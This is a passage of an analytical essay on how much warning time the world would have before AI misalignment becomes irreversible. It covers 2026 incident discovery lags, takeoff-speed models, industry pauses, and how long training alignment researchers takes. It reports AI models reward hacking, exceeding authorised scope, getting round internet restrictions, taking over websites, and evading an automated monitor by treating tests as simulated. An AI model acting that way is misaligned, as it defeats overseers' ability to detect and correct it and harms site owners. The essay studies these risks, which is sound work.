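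Each of these lags ended in a decision that was fairly easy to make. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and a company can do that without asking anyone. Rebuilding a research field would need agreement among funders, companies and probably governments, so these lags are better treated as a minimum for the recognition lag in the invented timeline, which was six months. Even with a lag of only two months, the dispersed field in that example would have needed 32 months and still been five months late.

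A lag also spans more progress when AI improves faster. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. At that rate, the seven months before anyone found the January incident contained about as much progress as 13 months at the earlier pace.

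### Problems caught before release

Developers have sometimes caught problems much sooner. In February Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking while training Mythos Preview, an earlier model. One sign was that the model wrote notes to a "reviewer" that nobody had mentioned. The company threw away three days of training and resumed from a point before the model had learned the habit. The evidence was only a few days old when Anthropic acted, because people were watching that training run.

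GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case at OpenAI of a problem found and acted on before release. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

By September, though, OpenAI knew to look for a model leaving its authorised scope, because that type of failure had embarrassed it in July. The result is therefore better evidence of how well developers test for failures they have already seen than for new ones. A check before release can also come too late. OpenAI said that the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face breach was a research prototype it had never meant to release. If a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it, the developer needs to find the problem before giving the model tools.

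### With fewer people looking

These lags occurred when the field was near its largest size. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, told Gallagher and colleagues, "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them." He thought nobody knew how widespread such behaviour was.

Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the fact. The four incidents consisted of seven runs. If reviewers had checked a random 10% of all runs, they would have had about a 52% chance of including at least one of the seven, compared with about 7% for a 1% sample. The 10% and 1% rates are invented, and a reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem. But the calculation suggests that a large cut in checking would leave many incidents undiscovered, which is worse than discovering them a little later.

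Software already does most of this reading, so a smaller field could still search many records, but less reliably. The July search, which relied on an AI agent, missed the transcripts that contained the January incident. Anthropic also tested whether one of its automated monitors would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only around 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

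People also make mistakes, especially when overloaded. By spring, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them, and its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. During a month-long freeze that began in April, staff flagged more than 10% of the tasks then in use.

Outsiders also shortened the lags. Anthropic began its July search in response to OpenAI's disclosure, and found the January incident because it was preparing records for METR. If research capacity had partly dispersed, the second discovery might never have happened. In a separate case, OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had taken over a German-language wiki and other sites until Reuters revealed it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

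Anthropic's first account, from July, would also have been harder to correct with fewer specialists. It implied that the remedy was mostly better containment, which security engineers could have provided. People who study how models reason needed weeks to show that there was also an alignment problem. If the field had dispersed, the reassuring account might have stood for much longer, and nobody would have had much reason to rebuild the field.

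More hopefully, Astral Codex Ten argues that early failures offer extra chances to respond, because people tend to ignore an obvious problem until it happens. Within about two weeks of the Hugging Face disclosure, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of pacing AI development. Most of the signatories already worked in AI, though, and some of the most prominent had thought about these risks for years. Astral Codex Ten also doubts that early failures would help with a superintelligence, which would try to avoid giving a suitable warning.

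METR's investigation of the four incidents could test Anthropic's account. The initial agreement was for eight weeks from September, with the option of an extension, but METR does not seem to have published any findings by late November. METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered a different subject and relied only on the company's internal August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on 16 October that METR's researchers could now use Anthropic's internal systems much as Anthropic's own staff do.

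## How much time would there be between a warning and the point of no return?

In a real reversal, how much a recognition lag of weeks or months, like those of 2026, would matter depends above all on the length of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond human ability. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. Most current models give a moderate takeoff, but that could mean a few months or several years.

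None of the models includes a point of no return. The arrival of AI far beyond human ability is a reasonable substitute, but the real point of no return could come earlier. This could happen, for instance, if AI systems were already doing most AI research and people could no longer judge the results. The models' intervals are therefore more likely to overstate warning time than understate it.

### Doublings of world output

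In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period. At 3% annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double, so even a four-year doubling would be extraordinary. Christiano reasoned that very powerful AI would come before incredibly powerful AI and would already speed up growth. He thought that AI capable of producing 50% annual growth would probably come years, rather than months or decades, before AI capable of producing 100%.

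A takeoff can meet this definition and still give little notice. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a case in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers and its output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as people to producing three times as much. Four years before AI matches people, it produces only about 1% as much as they do. That implies AI would add about 2% to world output in the first of those four years, 7% in the second, 20% in the third and 50% in the fourth. Economic statistics would give two or three years of clear notice. If AI output quadrupled each year instead, the takeoff would no longer count as slow.

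Christiano's definition is useful for measuring warning time only if AI affects the economy before it becomes dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected that assumption and expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until a superintelligence killed everyone within seconds. A less extreme objection is that companies may use their best systems on their own research first. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that AI companies were doing this, and that it would be much better if they automated their own jobs last. World output would then be a late indicator, and a reversal might come while growth still looked normal.

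### From a fifth of cognitive work to all of it

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, replaced economic growth with effective compute, a quantity closer to AI development. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. In Davidson's summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, capabilities rise continuously as training compute grows.

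Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could readily do 20% of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. He simulated the largest training run growing as people invested more and AI took over part of the research, and it covered that gap in a median of three years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

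The three-year median implies that effective compute grows by a factor of about 21 a year, which is plausible on more recent figures. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that training methods become 3 to 10 times as efficient each year and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold. Multiplied together, these imply that effective compute grows 10- to 33-fold a year, which would cover Davidson's gap in about two and a half to four years without any further speed-up. This is a rough check, because the largest training run need not grow at the same rate as the total number of chips.

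The size of the gap is Davidson's most important assumption. At his average pace, crossing a 100-fold gap would take a year and a half, and crossing a million-fold gap would take about four and a half years. On his median numbers, a reversal when AI could do 20% of cognitive work would leave three to four years of warning, while a reversal when AI could do all of it would leave less than a year.

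### AI that improves its own software

Davidson's later work at Forethought, a research nonprofit, is about what happens after AI can do all of AI research. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software, which makes them better at improving it again, so progress accelerates even if the number of chips stays the same. Diminishing returns counteract this acceleration, because the easiest improvements are made first.

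Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, by Eth and Davidson, compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown, to test whether the feedback from AI improving AI would be stronger than diminishing returns. Software probably improved faster, so the feedback would probably be stronger. The first systems able to fully automate AI development could then produce dramatically more advanced ones within months.

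The result depends on what counts as research effort. Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which includes both people and chips, weighted by spending. Staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, and one estimate puts salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If chips account for the rest, research effort has grown about threefold a year. The ratio is then about 1, the borderline, if efficiency triples each year, and about 2 if it grows tenfold. If only staff are counted and efficiency triples, the ratio is about 1.2. These are rough calculations from estimates that other people made for different purposes, but they suggest that nobody can yet tell whether the ratio for AI research is above or below 1.

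A ratio above 1 might also not be enough if the number of chips is fixed. A company could run millions of AI researchers, but they would still need chips for experiments. By one estimate, final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments used most of the rest. According to Cunningham and colleagues, an attempt to measure how well extra researchers can substitute for experiments was inconclusive.

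Forethought's estimate of how far such an explosion could go is even rougher. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden start with 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. After a millionfold improvement in software, these might become 30 million superintelligent researchers thinking at 120 times human speed. Davidson and Houlden call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers. The qualitative claim still shows the problem for a dispersed field, because a reversal that appeared only after full automation would leave it just months to rebuild.

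### Coding first, then research judgement

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers both the period before full automation and the period after it. The model has three stages:

1. AI gets better at programming until it can replace a company's entire coding staff, a milestone called the Automated Coder.
2. AI improves at research taste, meaning the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from the results. Once it matches the best human researcher, it can do all AI research without people.
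3. AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence or its progress fizzles out for lack of chips. A superintelligence is as far above the best humans as twice the distance between the best humans and the median professional, at almost every cognitive task.

After the first stage, extra coding ability helps less and less, because the company runs out of chips for experiments. Speed then depends mainly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than good ideas get harder to find. The model measures this by comparing how long AI takes to achieve each successive doubling of research speed. With the median settings, improvements in taste alone would make each doubling take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations each doubling is quicker than the last, and in 17% it takes at most 70% as long.

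Suppose, for illustration, that the first doubling takes four months. Five doublings would take 11 months if each took 70% as long as the last, and 30 months if each took 20% longer. Takeoff would be faster in the full model because companies keep buying chips.

The model gives a 26% chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance of doing so in under three years. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, raised these to 30% and 60%, mostly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These take longer to have an effect than software does. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, also treats software as only one of three feedback loops.

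In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project forecast a somewhat slower takeoff than before. The earlier version assumed that new methods improve AI immediately, but a company must first train a new model with them. Another modeller, Brendan Halstead, also set a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for steps that people or AIs can only do one after another. According to the update, all the group's forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention.

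Within three months of the model's publication, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised the original version for having 33 parameters, one of which could shift the Automated Coder's forecast date from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and gives a median of late 2032 for the automation of 99% of AI research. The AI Futures Project has since added two other ways of estimating when coding will be fully automated, and all three give similar dates. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs, and they admit they may have been biased towards confirming their existing views.

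### Early and late warnings

The models' takeoff lengths differ less than they seem to. Most of the variation in warning time comes from where the reversal falls.

| Model | Assumption that matters most | Warning while people still do most of the work | Warning once AI can do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, with AI output tripling yearly | AI affects the economy before it becomes dangerous | 2–4 years | About 1 year |
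| Open Philanthropy | Full automation needs 10,000 times the effective compute | 3–4 years | Under 1 year |
| Forethought | A fixed number of chips does not stop the feedback | Not modelled | Months |
| AI Futures Project | Research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find | Time to the Automated Coder, plus the interval in the next column | 30% chance of under 1 year, 30% of 1–3 years, 40% of longer |

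The time left before the Automated Coder is uncertain. Kokotajlo's simplest method starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. His median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. This gives about 21 months from the time of the update. If present uplift were only 1.2, it would give 33 months. An uplift of 1.2 is the top of the range that METR found in a study, but METR believed this range was biased downwards because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

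Different kinds of reversal would come at different times. Power-seeking learned from long tasks could show up well before AI can do its own research. Human checking would probably fail later, around the time systems could take over AI research. A sharp left turn would probably also come late, since Soares tied it to systems able to master unfamiliar fields. The kind of reversal most likely to surprise people who think alignment is easy is therefore also likely to leave the least time.

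If the 2026 incidents had been the first sign of a true reversal, the world would have had about two and a half years until the end of 2028, when Kokotajlo expects AI research to be fully automated. METR's simpler model gives more than six years. Neither figure includes the length of takeoff after full automation.

### How strong is the feedback now?

These intervals shrink if AI is already speeding up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues examined the conditions for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress gets faster even if nobody adds more researchers or chips. They looked at two feedback loops. Better methods can make further improvements easier or harder to find, and better methods also make AI more capable, which helps it find improvements. Acceleration sustains itself if

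effect of existing efficiency on new improvements + (effect of AI capability on new improvements × effect of efficiency on AI capability) > 1.

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, the first effect has been well below 1, and steady progress has required more and more researchers. So the result depends on whether AI's contribution makes up the difference.

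The nine economists used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the strength of this feedback. They found that the feedback would sustain itself only if each one-unit rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds them up, they estimate that the gain per unit has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, and is rising. The index has recently climbed by about 15 units a year. Over a year, a 9% gain per unit would make research about 3.6 times as productive, and a 15% gain about 8 times. By this measure the feedback is already strong but does not yet sustain itself.

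The estimate is fragile because it relies on those reports. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average speed-up of 4, far above METR's measurement. The AI Futures Project points out that if employees exaggerate by a constant amount, the trend in their answers is still informative, and uplift in these surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That assumption may not hold, though, because the employees work for the company that sells the tool.

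Acceleration could also start and then stall. Suppose two procedures each use half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI cuts the amount one of them needs to almost nothing. Overall efficiency doubles and then stops improving from that source. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Even so, at the present rate of a threefold gain a year, a doubling equals more than seven months of progress. If it happened in a few weeks, anyone trying to respond would lose most of that time.

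A spurt might be hard to see from outside. AI could become much better at optimising algorithms, where a program can check the result, while improving much less at other work in the economy. Companies do not publish how much computing power they devote to AI systems doing research, which is one of the quantities the economists need. Outsiders might not learn that the threshold had been crossed until some time afterwards.

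AI companies' own disclosures point to rapid change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a shift from pasting short snippets out of a chatbot to using agents that write and edit whole files. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though it used its own models to make the ratings. The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to a chart from an OpenAI report described by Willison (2026). Most of the rise came after late July, when Willison guesses staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Higher spending shows that researchers use AI more, but not how much faster they make progress.

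Cunningham and Shetty (2026) suggest in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that agents optimising an algorithm may be like a robot that picks the apples it can reach and leaves the higher ones to people. If so, an early burst of improvements would be weak evidence of whether AI could find the difficult ones.

Two of the economists work at METR, and their short note, METR (2026), is less reassuring than their 9% figure. They call the calibration very loose, don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. A September paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others was similarly tentative. According to Exame's coverage, it noted that some extrapolations had AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028.

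### What would a slowdown add?

A pause lengthens warning time only if it delays the point of no return. If one company stops while its rivals continue, the delay is at most the length of its lead. If that company stops training but continues its research, it may make up some of the lost time afterwards.

OpenAI's pause in August lasted two weeks and covered training aimed at deployment. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September, after another agent got round its internet restrictions, OpenAI announced a wider pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It tied the restart to better safeguards but gave no date, the Press Trust of India and the Associated Press reported. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Each pause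 of known length would have added at most a month or two, even if every rival had paused too.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for much more, "an extra year or two". His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, agreement within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Evaluators might shorten the recognition lag, but the extra year or two would have to come from the other two proposals, which need competitors to agree. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

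Anthropic had already given up a commitment that might have helped. When it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This is reasonable for one company, since a pause by a developer that is level with its rivals delays very little. But it means nobody can count on a company pausing alone when the race is close, which is when warning time is likely to be shortest.

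Governments had not agreed on a slowdown by early October. President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The accord he signed with six technology companies on 29 September covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and does not include a delay. The United States and China also announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a series of talks, which could lead to a slowdown.

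The longest proposed delay comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a course of action. In it, the two governments act together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The plan depends on each country being able to check what the other is doing, which the AI Futures Project thinks is feasible because about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres. *AI 2040* puts the chance of this or something like it at 5–20%. Multiplying that by the 120-month delay gives an average of 6 to 24 months, but the average is misleading because most outcomes would add little time and a few would add years.

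| Measure | Position by early October 2026 | Most it would add to warning time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Finished | About half a month |
| Anthropic's pause of higher-risk training environments | Lasted several weeks | 1–2 months |
| OpenAI's September pause | No end date announced | Unknown |
| A pause by one company with a lead | Anthropic's policy since February | The length of the lead |
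| Amodei's extra year or two | Rivals have not agreed a pace | 12–24 months |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | None |
| US–China agreement on the lines of *AI 2040* | Talks announced, no agreement | About 120 months |

These figures assume that progress resumes at its old speed once a slowdown ends, but it may resume faster. Kokotajlo warned Rodriguez and Cox that if countries agreed to stop just short of an intelligence explosion and the agreement later collapsed, they could have 10 or even 100 times as many chips as before and race faster. At the present growth rate, a two-year pause that didn't limit chip production would end with about 11 times as many chips. His plan therefore calls for destroying the data centres built since the agreement if the agreement collapses. A pause without a similar rule would give the world more time before AI research was automated, but it could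 shorten the interval afterwards, which is already the shortest in the models.

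## How long does it take to train an alignment researcher?

In the invented timeline, the dispersed field had 18 months to return to its former capacity. That is realistic only if enough people can do useful research within that time. Some former researchers might return, engineers could switch from other machine-learning work, and graduates might apply in large numbers after a public alarm. But most newcomers would need supervision from senior researchers, who take the longest to train.

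Hardly anyone has measured these durations. Most of the figures come from people who hire or train researchers, and the figure for returning researchers is only an estimate.

| Recruit | Time needed | To do what | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former alignment researcher | 1–6 months | Resume research | Estimate, by comparison with engineers |
| Machine-learning engineer | 6–12 months | Run experiments in an existing programme | Practitioners' guesses |
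| New graduate | About 1 year with strong research experience, 3–4 years without | Research with some supervision | Lengths of fellowships and doctorates, small alumni surveys |
| Senior researcher | 4 years or more | Set an agenda and supervise others | Practitioners' guesses and a few careers |

### Former researchers

People who return already know how to do the research, and former colleagues can vouch for them. In late 2025 MATS, the mentoring programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a trusted colleague's endorsement, than to credentials, interviews or publications. A returning researcher would lose some of this advantage if those colleagues had left too.

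No study seems to have measured how fast alignment researchers lose their skills after leaving. The nearest evidence is about how fast the work changes. Some teams at the largest AI companies told MATS that their processes had "completely changed" in three years, and that they were moving towards AI agents that build entire features. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by yams, Jones and colleagues, reported on 31 interviews from early 2024, in which most organisations wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an established line of research. The organisations MATS interviewed in late 2025 still wanted such people, but most of the technical ones expected people who open new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, because AI would do more of the routine experiments. Someone who left in 2024 and whose main strength was writing experiment code quickly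 would probably find that skill less valuable on returning.

Judgement should last longer than skill with particular tools. MATS's interviewees found that experienced engineers got more out of coding agents than junior engineers did, because they noticed when the agent's code was badly designed. Catching up on tools may also be quick, since everyone's experience of them is short. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd said that young people could do well for this reason.

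How much skill a former researcher loses probably depends on where they went. Someone who moved to a product team at an AI company would keep up with the tools, but someone who went to work on factory farming, as Garriga-Alonso suggested, might not. Either way, their ability to set a research agenda may fade. People develop that ability through regular debate with other researchers, according to yams and colleagues, and a dispersed field would have few such debates. Still, a former researcher should not need longer than an engineer learning the subject for the first time, so the upper estimate is six months.

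### Engineers who switch

Experimental researchers hired from outside the field can need "six months or more of upskilling" because the work requires deep specialist knowledge, according to interviewees in a report by yams and colleagues. This was the interviewees' impression, and the report gives no records of how long individual people took. One account suggests that six months may be too short. In *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far*, a software developer with several years of senior experience describes planning about six months for the switch in 2022 and lists underestimating its complexity as the first mistake.

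Engineers already at an AI company could be useful sooner, but mainly for building safety methods into commercial models without making the models worse at other things. MATS's interviewees distinguished this work from research on new safety methods. Companies mostly give it to their own engineers, who know the systems, and outsiders have no way to practise it. After a partial dispersal, a company could probably restore this work within months, but it would still need researchers to find a remedy worth building in.

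### New graduates and the fellowship route

MATS offers the best-documented route into the field. Its main programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Fellows work full-time on a research project, meet a mentor for at least an hour a week and usually see a research manager weekly. MATS says that about 75% of fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. With the extension, the route takes about 9 to 15 months.

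MATS fellows produce most of their results in the program's extension. MATS followed 36 fellows through an earlier, four-month version of the extension in 2024. Nearly all said that in the first ten weeks they had only begun to build momentum and were far from publishable results. By the end, about 75% had released something, such as a paper, a blog post or code.

The same study gives the closest thing to a measured training time. Five months after the extension, and about a year after the fellows had started, MATS heard back from 18 of the 36. Eleven of the 18 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, and three had no job. If none of the non-respondents were in the field, the share would be 31%. A third of those who replied were doing independent research, and several of the group had tried and failed to join a leading AI company. A year of training was therefore enough to get many of them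 working on AI safety, though often without a team.

A larger alumni survey in 2025 drew 123 responses. It was voluntary, so successful alumni were probably more likely to answer, and MATS (2026) advises treating the results as an upper bound. The employment figures are also inconsistent. A table shows at least 83% of respondents from every cohort working at AI safety organisations, while the text gives a range of 50% to 80% or more. The publication figures are more useful here. In the two newest cohorts, 12 of 33 respondents had published since joining, compared with 39 of 53 in the four cohorts before them. Differences between the cohorts may explain part of that gap, but it is consistent with new researchers taking a year or so to produce visible work.

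MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field. That figure is probably a fair guide to MATS itself, but a weaker guide to how long training takes from scratch, because the programme selects people who are nearly ready. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in summer 2026. According to yams and colleagues, acquiring the skills for a meaningful contribution usually takes years, and they found it more reliable to choose applicants who were "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a fast learner from the beginning. Kidd put the median fellow's age at 27 and said fellows with research experience did much better on average.

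For a graduate without that experience, a doctorate is a better comparison. Fellows in the 2024 study described one as a three- to four-year commitment, and many American doctorates take longer. Even three years is twice the rebuild time in the invented timeline.

Other fellowships don't offer an obvious shortcut. One Astra fellow, who wrote the April 2026 hiring review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, received six months of full-time support, though in a track for people who build the field rather than do research. Hiring managers told MATS that three-month projects were often too short to show whether someone could work without close supervision. Some suggested four-week trials instead, which would let an organisation assess four or five times as many people but produce less research. After a reversal, such trials could help organisations quickly assess returning researchers and experienced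 engineers, but would not train them.

Selecting the right beginners is also hard. In MATS's 2026 analysis, application data explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. A standard coding test predicted who got in but was almost unrelated to those ratings. An emergency programme that admitted many more people could not count on identifying the best ones in advance.

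### Researchers who can supervise others

The fourth group includes people who can decide which questions are worth asking and keep a team working on them. In 2024, yams and colleagues wrote that it was nearly impossible to hire people from outside AI safety who could create new research directions, because the best way to learn to reason about the subject is to spend a long time doing it. Even recognising such a person usually took several experts weeks of conversation.

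No one seems to have measured how long it takes to train an alignment researcher. Few people have five or more years of direct experience in AI safety, according to BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, so employers accept people with strong records on similar projects elsewhere. By the start of 2026, when MATS had been running for about four years, at least one former fellow, Apollo Research head Marius Hobbhahn, had become a mentor. Kidd counts him among a few exceptional people whom the programme mainly tries not to hold back, so going from fellow to mentor within four years is possible but probably quick. Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, who both helped to define interpretability, became influential very young, but a rebuilding plan couldn't count on finding people like them.

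### Why mentors set the pace

New researchers need someone to tell them when a question is too vague, an experiment can't answer it, or a result is probably a bug. MATS's interviewees said that each senior researcher could do this for only a few people before the quality dropped, even when there was money to hire more. Organisations that can't supervise juniors hire only people who need little supervision. Fewer juniors get the experience that would make them senior, so the shortage of supervisors continues.

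The number of people each mentor or manager supervises varies a lot. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors, or about three fellows per mentor, though in a discussion of that cohort one mentor recalled having taken ten. For the summer of 2026, Kidd expected 120 fellows and 50 to 60 mentors. Another MATS document gives about 100 mentors per cohort, perhaps because it counts people who share a project. Kidd believed that one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 people reporting to them. Company teams can evidently take on many people per manager, but mostly by hiring people who can soon lead others.

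Mentors also have other work. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group, fellows get at least an hour a week with their mentor, and two or three hours is not unusual. Two fellows could take up to six hours of a mentor's week, not counting time spent reading their results. In an emergency, mentors could put their own research aside and teach more. But they would also be the people best able to work on a remedy, so faster rebuilding could lengthen solution time.

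Research managers, who help fellows plan projects and get past obstacles, can take over some of the mentoring. Fellows in the 2024 extension found them more helpful than during the main programme, partly because the fellows saw less of their mentors. In 2024 yams and colleagues thought organisations could often hire good managers from outside. By April 2026, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* listed research managers among the hardest people to find.

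The accounts from 2024 to 2026 agree that senior people are scarce, but they are less independent than they look. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* relies partly on MATS's interviews, and both MATS and BlueDot run training programmes that benefit from a perceived shortage of talent. However, they mostly describe a shortage of experienced people, which short programmes can't quickly fix.

The number of people in training suggests that in 2026 the field is short of supervised jobs rather than beginners. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships that year, but questioned whether the often-quoted figure of 80% staying in the field was reliable across all programmes. If 80% of 2,000 fellows did take full-time technical jobs, the field would gain 1,600 people in a year, more than twice its estimated total in 2025. At its recent growth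 rate, it gains fewer than 200. Some fellows do more than one fellowship, start doctorates or work alone, and the headcount may be too low, but these explanations probably don't account for the whole gap. A shortage of mentors is not the only reason for the lack of jobs, since some larger organisations told MATS they had room to grow but couldn't get permission to hire.

### A worked example

Suppose a field has 80 mentors, which is between MATS's two figures, and no other researchers. Each mentor takes two new fellows a year. Training lasts a year, 75% of fellows then stay, and those who stay can become mentors three years after they started. The number of new researchers each year is

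mentors × fellows per mentor × share who stay = 80 × 2 × 0.75 = 120.

After one year the field has 200 people, and after two it has 320. In the fourth year the first 120 graduates begin to mentor, so 200 mentors train 300 new researchers and the total reaches 740. These inputs are rough, and the assumption that everyone who stays becomes a mentor is optimistic.

| Field at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
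|---|---|---|---|
| 80 mentors, 2 fellows each | 200 | 320 | 740 |
| 40 mentors, 2 fellows each | 100 | 160 | 370 |
| 40 mentors, 4 fellows each | 160 | 280 | 880 |
| 40 mentors, 2 fellows each, and 20 former mentors return after a year | 120 | 210 | 480 |

Losing half the mentors halves the size of the field at every date and delays its growth by more than a year. The field with 80 mentors reaches 320 people after two years, while the field with 40 doesn't reach that size until the fourth year.

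If fellows took five years instead of three to become mentors, the totals after one and two years would be the same, but the four-year totals would fall to 560 with 80 mentors and 280 with 40. A field that has to rebuild in 18 months can therefore rely only on the mentors it still has or can bring back.

If each mentor's load doubles, the 40 mentors produce almost as large a field after two years as 80 would have, and a larger one after four years. This assumes that a mentor can train four people as well as two, which the hiring managers doubted. It also assumes that the mentors still have time for research, or that their research isn't needed.

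Headcount overstates what the new field could do. After two years, three quarters of the people in the 40-mentor field would have at most two years of training. They could run experiments on questions someone else had chosen. If the reversal had shown that the old methods no longer worked, the field would also need new questions, and only the 40 mentors would have much experience choosing them.

Former mentors add more people than just themselves because they can teach as soon as they return. In the example, 20 former mentors who come back after a year add 110 people by the end of the fourth year, including themselves, while filling the same 20 places with engineers would add 20.

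## How long does it take to staff organisations and restart experiments?

Former mentors can speed up a rebuild only if they have an employer with money, computers and access to the models that caused the alarm. Several organisations have built up this kind of capacity since 2023, and some left records with dates. All of them could hire from a field that still existed, which organisations rebuilding after the field had dispersed could not do.

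### A government institute

The UK AI Security Institute has the most complete record. It began as a taskforce in June 2023, when Ian Hogarth became its chair. Its parent department employed about 1,500 civil servants, only one of whom was a researcher in frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) measured progress in the team's combined years of experience, which rose from that researcher's three to more than 50 in 11 weeks. By the autumn the total was 150, according to Hogarth in *Frontier AI Taskforce*.

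Growth then slowed, with the total rising only from 150 to 168 between November and January, when the team had 23 technical researchers (Hogarth, 2024, *AI Safety Institute*). By May 2024 the team had just over 30. The institute had begun testing companies' unreleased models by February, less than eight months after it started. In May, after 11 months, it published its first technical results, from April tests of public models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. In February Hogarth still described the institute's more basic safety research as work for the coming months. A field looking for a remedy would need that kind of research most.

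The institute hired quickly at first by recruiting people already trained elsewhere, at companies such as DeepMind and safety groups including Redwood Research. If the 168 years of experience belonged to the 23 researchers, they averaged about seven years each. The institute hired roughly three technical researchers a month in its first eight months. At that rate, 30 organisations could add 300 people in little more than three months, so recruitment procedures would not make a rebuild slow. Finding 300 people with that much experience would be much harder.

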